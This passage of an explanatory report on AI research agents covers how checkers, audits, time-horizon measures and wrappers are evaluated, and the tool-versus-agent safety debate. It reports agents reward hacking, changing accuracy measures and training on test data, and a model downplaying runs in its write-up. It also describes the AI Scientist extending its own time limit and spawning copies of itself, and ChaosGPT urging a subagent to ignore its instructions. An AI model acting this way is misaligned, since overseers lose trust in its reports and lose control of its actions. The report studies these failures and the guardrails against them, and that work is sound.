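Luo and colleagues measured how much a checker gains from seeing the code and logs. For each of their four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for it. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. The gain was largest for leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

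This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the faults were known and only the information given to the checker changed. It supports the researchers' recommendation that conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers. But even with full access, the checker missed 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. ResearchArena's reviewing agents also had the files and still rated a paper with an inflated claim among the best.

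### Registering the plan first

If an agent has to record its hypothesis, its measure of success and the number of runs before it starts, a reader can see if nine runs are missing from its report. Medical researchers register their trials for this reason. There is little evidence so far on whether this works for research agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's honest report on the TabPFN question followed such a record, but that was a single run with no comparison.

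Related findings suggest that a plan alone is not enough. Agent Laboratory chose its measure of accuracy while planning and kept to it, but the choice depended on the order of the list. The AI Scientist had the measures in its instructions but often used others. Prasad and colleagues also had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Reward hacking occurred in 56% of the runs with or without this step. Code or a person outside the loop would therefore need to compare a registered plan with what the agent did.

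### Human audit

People still judge the difficult cases. Li and colleagues report that METR needed the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun to tell real improvements from brittle ones, such as programs that stopped training the moment they reached the target. The PostTrainBench team had to audit its leaderboard again after agents built training data around test questions or submitted models someone else had trained.

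The quality of an audit depends on how much time people spend on it. The AI Scientist's developers checked the code of "Compositional Regularization" before they submitted the paper, but described the overlap in its data only in a later, closer analysis.

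## Did the gains since 2023 come from the model or from the wrapper?

Both the model and the wrapper have changed since AutoGPT stalled on simple web questions. Running different models in the same wrapper, then the same model in different wrappers, can separate their contributions. Such comparisons suggest that most of the gains came from the model, although today's models also do some of the work that the wrapper did in 2023.

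A comparison that changes both the model and the wrapper is harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues replaced both when they repeated the TabPFN experiment, so if the second paper had been good, nobody could have told which change had helped.

The share of the gain credited to the model can also depend on which change is counted first. Suppose an old model completes 10% of its tasks in an old wrapper and 20% in a new one, while a new model completes 50% and 80%. Starting from the old pair, changing the model first adds 40 points, and changing the wrapper then adds 30. In the opposite order, the wrapper adds 10 points and the model adds 60. The total gain is 70 points either way, but there is no single correct way to divide it.

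### Better models in the same wrapper

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same AutoGPT-style loop had already raised the success rate in the 2023 household games from 7% to 49%. Yamada and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on a wide range of language models and scored the resulting papers with their automated reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a trend that strong would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop.

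The weakness is the grader, a language model that reads only the manuscript. A newer model might score higher because it writes more convincingly, even if its experiments are no sounder. *The Little Scientist* (2026) also objects that the grader shares the biases of the models whose work it scores.

Yamada and colleagues found that papers also improved with more computing per paper. So if two systems use different amounts of computing, an improvement from the extra computing can look like the result of a better wrapper.

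### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

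chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, an agent with a horizon of two hours would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

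*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Forty hours is 600 times four minutes, or a little over nine doublings. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks several times. Its older set had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably, and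 the update added much longer ones.

Cheating, or reward hacking, makes the figures less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). R&D World reported that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

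Time horizons don't isolate the model's contribution either. For each new model, METR chooses a wrapper, such as Codex, Claude Code or a simple ReAct loop, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The ninefold doubling therefore reflects gains from both models and wrappers.

### What The Agentic Scientist adds to its models

Sakana AI's newest research system allows a closer look at the wrapper. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a system with two layers. The inner layer is a coding agent, which is a language model in its own wrapper, such as Codex or Claude Code. The outer layer coordinates several of these agents:

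1. One agent writes down a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist, without running any experiments.
2. Another agent writes the code, tests it and checks it against the list.
3. The results go into a memory that all the parallel workers share.
4. After a fixed number of such cycles, further agents run ablations on the best program, write a paper and check its claims against the data.

An early version of the system helped produce a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted. People chose the topic, moved the method to new tasks and corrected overstated claims, so the acceptance is weak evidence of what the system can do on its own.

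Lange and colleagues compared models and inner wrappers while keeping the outer layer fixed. They ran 14 combinations of model and wrapper on five research tasks, 70 projects in all, and scored the resulting papers with the AI Scientist's automated reviewer. Newer models generally scored higher. With the same model, the choice of wrapper made little difference, and no wrapper was best with every model. OpenCode came last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each combination's average score covers only five papers, so these changes in rank may be noise.

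Each of the 70 projects had a measured result as well as a paper, so the grader's reviews can be checked against the results. On four of the five tasks, projects with better results tended to get better reviews; on the fifth there was little connection. When Lange and colleagues ranked the projects within each task and then pooled all 70, the correlation between results and reviews was 0.44. The grader's scores therefore partly reflect how well the method worked, but the results account for only about a fifth of the variation (0.44² ≈ 0.19).

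The gap between models was large on another task, which was to improve a method that converts a long document into extra weights for a language model. The language model then has to recall a particular four-digit number from the document. Opus 5 in Claude Code reached 98% accuracy, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex came close to a perfect score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a wrapper called Pi, levelled off below 50% with the same outer layer and number of cycles. The inner wrappers also differed, but the matched comparisons suggest that they were not the main reason for the gap.

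Lange and colleagues then changed parts of the outer layer on another task, in which Opus 4.7 had to improve a program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems. They ran each version three times. They also removed the checking step from the system's separate tool for drawing diagrams. A language model compares the tool's diagrams with diagrams made by people, and a score of 50 means the two are rated equal.

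| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two parallel workers instead of one | Similar best score in less than half the time |
| Four workers instead of two | No further improvement |
| No shared memory | Slower progress; no significant difference in the final best score |
| No checking step for diagrams | Score falls from 37.5 to 31.8 |

Lange and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reliable autonomy depends on the coordinating layer as well as the model. Their results for the research itself support a narrower claim, that coordination saves time. But with three runs per version, the tests could easily miss a modest difference in the final score, and none of them compares the whole outer layer with a single coding agent working alone.

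The layer also failed to catch an important error. In two of its three runs on the same mathematics task in Pi, Kimi K3 changed how the program measured accuracy. The program took a majority vote over several answers to each problem instead of using one answer, which raised the score without improving the training. The checklist had no item against this, and people found it only when they inspected the programs afterwards.

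### Weaker models need more help

The value of a wrapper seems to depend on the model inside it. *YouRA* (2026) tested this on another research system by removing one of four components at a time, such as the reflection step or the independent controller. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, every reduced system scored below version 2 of the AI Scientist, but with the newer Sonnet 4.6, they all scored above it. The full system still scored highest with each of the three models tested, so the better model only partly made up for the missing component.

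This fits the earlier finding that ResearchArena's papers, written with a thin wrapper, scored about as well as those from the much more expensive FARS. It also means a component may help less now than it did in an ablation with a 2024 model.

### Wrappers that rewrite themselves

Some loops try to improve the wrapper automatically. If the model stays the same, any real gain must come from the new wrapper or from a larger budget that it uses.

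Kirgis and colleagues describe two such systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code. It selects which agents to keep by their scores on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Parts of the search procedure stay fixed. Weco's AIDE2 (2026) has an inner loop that runs experiments and an outer loop that changes the inner loop's tools and instructions. The outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps it if the score improves. Kirgis and colleagues count this among the tasks on which agents have beaten human experts.

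When a wrapper is chosen as the best of many, the fair measure of its gain is its score on tasks that were not used to choose it.

Lange and colleagues ran a test of this kind on an algorithm that The Agentic Scientist had designed. The system had selected the algorithm for how well it taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The researchers then tried it on seven control tasks that the search had not used, and it matched or beat CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method, on five. A self-improving wrapper also needs to be tested on tasks that its search did not use, preferably with a second model as well, to show whether it has improved in general or only become better suited to the model that wrote it.

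### Training inside the loop

Comparisons between old and new models don't show how training has changed. The models in the 2023 loops had learned to continue text and to answer in a chat. Developers now also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and a program scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

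GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries to repair a program eight times and two of the repairs pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts, including any useful habits such as reading an error message before editing the code.

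*SciLENS* (2026) shows how much training can matter when the tools stay the same. It tested models on searching the scientific literature and combining what several papers report. Before training, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B had access to all the tools but scored only 0.13 and 0.17 on two benchmarks. It often could not interpret a tool's response or carry out several searches in a sensible order. Training on examples improved its scores substantially, and reinforcement learning then added about 0.10 on the second benchmark. The study isolates the effect of training unusually well, but it covers only one fairly small model and one kind of work.

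Recent progress also points to training. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. In METR's November update, models also had to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If better wrappers had produced most of the gains, the gap between easily checked tasks and tasks that require judgement would probably be smaller, though judgement may be harder to improve by any method.

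### What "an ordinary language model in a loop" now means

The model now does some of the work that the wrapper used to do. AutoGPT needed extra code to repair the model's faulty commands and a "criticism" field to make it review its plan. Training on tool use gives a model practice in writing valid commands and responding to their results, so a modern wrapper can leave most of this out. The wrapper still has to run the commands, store the history, enforce permissions and decide when to call the model again.

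When an experiment puts a new model in an old wrapper, all of this counts as the model's contribution. That is correct, but the loop may still have mattered, because the model may have learned these skills by working in similar loops during training. Lange and colleagues found no consistent advantage for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Code with Opus 5, though such training might be expected to make a model do best in its own developer's wrapper.

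"An ordinary language model in a loop" was a fair description of AutoGPT, whose model had learned mainly to write and converse. It still fits a single call to a current model, which takes in text, produces text and stops. But the word "ordinary" can mislead, because current models have learned to do more than answer questions and have already worked in loops during training. Karpathy's autoresearch loop can be sketched in a few lines largely because the agent it calls already knows how to edit a program, run it and respond when it crashes.

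## Does a loop turn a question-answering model into an agent, and is that dangerous?

A loop gives a question-answering model a way to act and a goal that carries over from one call to the next, both of which it otherwise lacks. A model in a loop can therefore be an agent, though often a poor one. How dangerous the agent is depends on what the loop can do, how capable the model is and what goal someone gives it.

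People argued about this long before BabyAGI, because some of them hoped to keep AI safe by building systems that only answer questions. The argument that this would not last has four steps:

1. A system that only answers questions is fairly safe, partly because a person decides what to do with the answers.
2. That person is slow and costly.
3. A short program can do the person's job.
4. Someone will therefore write the program.

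### Tools and agents

The best-known case for the first step comes from Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why he did not recommend donating to an institute that studied the risks of AI. One of his objections was that it neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps is a tool. It compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the result:

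```
action = best_action(goal, data)
show(action)        # a tool stops here
execute(action)     # an agent does this instead
```

Karnofsky argued that programmers who can separate calculating the best action from executing it can always choose to show the result instead. But the same separation makes it easy for anyone who has the tool to change the last line of the program so that it executes the action.

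He had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that they would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act before one is very sure of it, and his remedy was security measures to stop them. The conventional wisdom proved to be weak protection in 2023, when AutoGPT's developers released continuous mode despite their own warning about it.

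Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, questioned whether a human operator makes the system safe. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) gives the example of a system that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to trust the system. Asking for understandable plans does not solve this, because a system that chose its explanations for their effect on the reader might choose a false one.

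People may also stop checking answers that they could check. For example, AutoGPT let users approve several commands in advance. The person therefore protects against bad answers only while they are able and willing to judge them.

### What the person costs

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argued that users will prefer agents because a person slows the machine down. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the time. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of trading.

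Suppose a model takes a minute to answer, and the operator takes four minutes to run the answer and report back. A script does the operator's part almost instantly.

| Time for the model's answer | One round with a person | One round with a script | Speedup from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 300 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 times |
| 6 seconds | 246 seconds | 6 seconds | 41 times |

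When a person operates the model, making the model ten times as fast shortens each round by only 18%. As the model gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the time each round takes.

Waiting for a person may still be worthwhile if they improve the result. Gwern describes how the human contribution changed in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

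Research does not seem to have reached that point. All of Infinity Machine's new results came from sessions with an operator, and the graders of the shadow evaluations complained mainly about the agents' choice of experiments. So the second step holds for speed and cost, but a person still improves the quality of open research. The person adds least where code can score every attempt, and unattended loops have also done best there.

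Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always choose just to answer. It can also choose what to learn from, such as by running the most informative experiment. Early language models didn't fit this argument well, because they acquired most of their abilities by predicting text that people had already written. The later gains from training models to use tools on tasks fit it better.

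### Writing the script

BabyAGI appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, responded that spring with *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. According to Herd, BabyAGI took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. He had expected people to build such loops, but not so easily. He predicted an internet full of language-model bots within a year.

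The fourth step therefore came true almost at once, but the bots took longer. In a later comment on his post, Herd said progress was slow mainly because models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had expected until developers trained them for it, and because they had trouble with web pages until they could process images.

The third step needs a qualification too. A short program can easily do the clerical part of the operator's job, but judging the results is harder, as the 2023 loops showed. A simple loop also runs whatever the model proposes, without deciding whether to act at all. The first step's case for safety depended on the operator making that decision.

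*Tools want to become agents* takes the argument further and suggests that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks an AI for the best plan their resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers the case where people will build agents anyway. Harmless models that plan well would then add to the danger, because the first serious agents could use their skills immediately. It might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning models, so that agents arrive before the models get too good at planning. AutoGPT did arrive while its model was weak, but models have kept improving, so an early start helps only if people use the time to learn how to control agents.

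### Where the goal is

BabyAGI's goal is a line of text. If the user replaces "solve world hunger" with another goal, the same program and model work on that instead. So it is unclear whether anything in the system has the goal, or whether the model just processes the text without having any goal.

One influential view, from 2022, is that a language model is a *simulator*. It has learned to predict how texts continue, and those texts come from many people with incompatible aims. Supporters compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything an animal does without sharing its aims. If a prompt describes an ambitious villain, the model produces what such a villain might write, and it produces the villain's downfall just as readily if the story calls for it. When a model is trained to predict text, nobody scores the effects of its outputs on the world, so there is no obvious reason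 for it to develop aims of its own.

On this view, the model continues the text as a character who behaves like an agent, but the model itself is not an agent. The loop maintains the same character from one prompt to the next because the wrapper repeats the character's goal each time.

This described the models of 2022 better than it describes current ones. Developers now also train models on tasks and reward successful outcomes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want this. If that is right, a current model running in a loop may have tendencies that did not come from the prompt.

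The alternative is to ignore inner goals and look at what the whole system does over time. A chess program may not want anything, but assuming it wants to win predicts its moves well. One can test a loop by putting an obstacle in its way and seeing whether it finds another route to the same result. The 2023 loops often failed this test by repeating an action that had just not worked. Claude Opus 4.8 passed it in the TabPFN run, when it repaired its crashing machines.

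Agency then becomes a matter of degree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list three factors: the range of possible actions, how strongly the system pursues its goal, and its intelligence. The model supplies most of the intelligence. The wrapper has a large effect on the other two:

| System | Possible actions | Pursuit of the goal |
|---|---|---|
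| Chatbot, one call | Text for a person to read | Ends with the reply |
| BabyAGI without tools | Text that returns to the same model | Goal in every prompt, but no evidence from outside |
| AutoGPT in continuous mode | Web searches, files, Python programs | Goal in every prompt, but frequent repetition |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Changes to one file | Wrapper keeps only changes that improve the score |
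| Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluations | Open web, rented machines, email | Days of work and repairs, with some instructions forgotten |

For judging danger, a system's behaviour matters more than where its goal is located, because a harmful email does the same damage whether the goal behind it came from the model, the character or the prompt. The simulator view is more useful for predicting what happens when someone changes the instructions. A new prompt replaces a goal that exists only in the old prompt, but it may not be enough if training has put part of the goal into the model's weights.

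### ChaosGPT and the time limit

About a week after AutoGPT came out, a user ran it in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, with goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb. It then started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get it to ignore its instructions, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

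ChaosGPT supports the fourth step of the argument, because someone gave the loop a terrible goal, seriously or not, within days of its creation. But ChaosGPT is poor evidence about how dangerous such a loop can be. It was harmless because its model was weak and its list of commands was short, and current models are far more capable.

The other incident involved version 1 of the AI Scientist, which had a harmless goal. Each experiment had a time limit, and when experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its program faster. In another run, its program kept starting new copies of itself until a person intervened. A third run filled nearly a terabyte of storage by saving the model after every training step.

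The model received a message that the program had run out of time, and extending the limit is one way to stop that message, so none of this requires a wish to escape control. The same habit of working around errors was useful elsewhere. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every successful run the system noticed the error and fixed it. It worked around the missing folder and the time limit in much the same way, and only the developers knew that the limit was deliberate.

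The developers recommended running the system in a strict sandbox that isolates its programs from the rest of the computer, caps its storage and blocks internet access except to the database of papers. A limit that the wrapper enforces from outside does not depend on the model treating it as a rule rather than a bug.

### Plans that people can read

Some researchers think wrappers make AI safer. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* recommends prioritizing agents built from language models for this reason. Herd saw a similar advantage in 2023, though he was alarmed by much else. People give these systems goals in English, and the systems plan in English, so a person can read the plan. Code can record each step, refuse certain commands and stop the loop between calls. An AI that did all its planning inside a neural network would give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

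Readable notes have proved useful. In InnovationEval, for example, Claude Fable 5 played down the repeated runs in its write-up, but its notes showed what the runs were for.

The main objection is that written reasoning may not match the causes of an action. A neural network produces each word through calculations that nobody can read directly, and the text is not a record of them. Even in a system as simple as AutoGPT, the reasoning and the action can differ, because the program runs the command in a reply regardless of the "thoughts" written next to it. Training can also teach models to hide their reasoning.

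A worrying plan is a good reason to stop a loop, but a reassuring one is weak evidence that the loop is safe. A log of the commands is more reliable, because the wrapper records what it ran. But logs prevent harm only if a person or another program checks them in time. In an unattended run, a person may not read about a mistake until days later, as happened when an agent exposed an access token in the shadow evaluations.

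Herd pointed out that goals written in English also have problems, because a model can misinterpret them or lose them among its subgoals. In his later comment, he put more weight on another advantage, that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended and a wrapper can reinforce this. That would help with a careless user, but not with one whose instructions are harmful.

### Drexler's services

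The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that people can still make the large decisions when they are removed from the small steps. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, such as translation or engineering design. In a talk of the same name (EA Global, 2018), he described a service as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Developing new AI systems can itself be a service. Agents would be one kind of product, and progress would not depend on them.

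Drexler accepts much of the scripting argument. He distinguishes between taking part in the work, guiding it and monitoring it. People can leave the fast inner loop of AI research to machines and still guide and monitor it from outside. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Waiting for a person at every step slows the work a lot, but having a person set the direction once a month hardly slows it at all.

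Many unattended loops fit this description, including Karpathy's autoresearch. In nearly every system that has produced good results, a person chose the problem.

However, the limits on a service are usually settings that are easy to change. In Infinity Machine's first autonomous run, the goal was worded so broadly that it left the choice of problem to an agent. Drexler acknowledges that AI services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors, and he calls for more study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". It adds that people could probably build dangerous agents with the same methods they use to build safe ones. This is true of almost any approach, so it is little reason to give up on tools in particular.

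### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate claims, a distinction that can easily be lost in a model that only imitates text.

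The design is meant to prevent the AI from developing its own goals. Training would not reward the AI for its effects on the real world. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters, the AI could answer as if it did not exist or had no influence on events.

Bengio and colleagues concede that none of this stops someone from putting the system in a loop. A user could ask how to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and ask again. Their proposal therefore deals with agency that emerges by accident during training, and they rely on technical guardrails, security measures and law to deal with agency that someone adds on purpose.

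The guardrail would be the Scientist AI itself, which would check the actions of other systems. In a simple loop, it would restore the decision that the script left out:

```
answer = model(prompt)
if harm_probability(answer) < limit:
    output = run(answer)
else:
    output = "blocked"
```

This does not depend on people preferring slow tools to fast agents, because a program does the checking. But the limit has to be very strict for long runs. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of causing harm. If a run consists of 1,000 actions right at that limit, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

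1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Keeping the risk for the whole run at 1% would require a limit of about 0.001% for each action, and the guardrail would have to estimate such small probabilities accurately. Bengio and colleagues suggest a more cautious limit when the estimate is uncertain, which would also block more harmless actions.

In 2025 the Scientist AI was a research plan, so no one knows whether a guardrail could be that accurate. Even a perfect guardrail would protect only the loops that include it, and someone who wants an unguarded agent can delete the check as easily as Nakajima could leave it out of BabyAGI.
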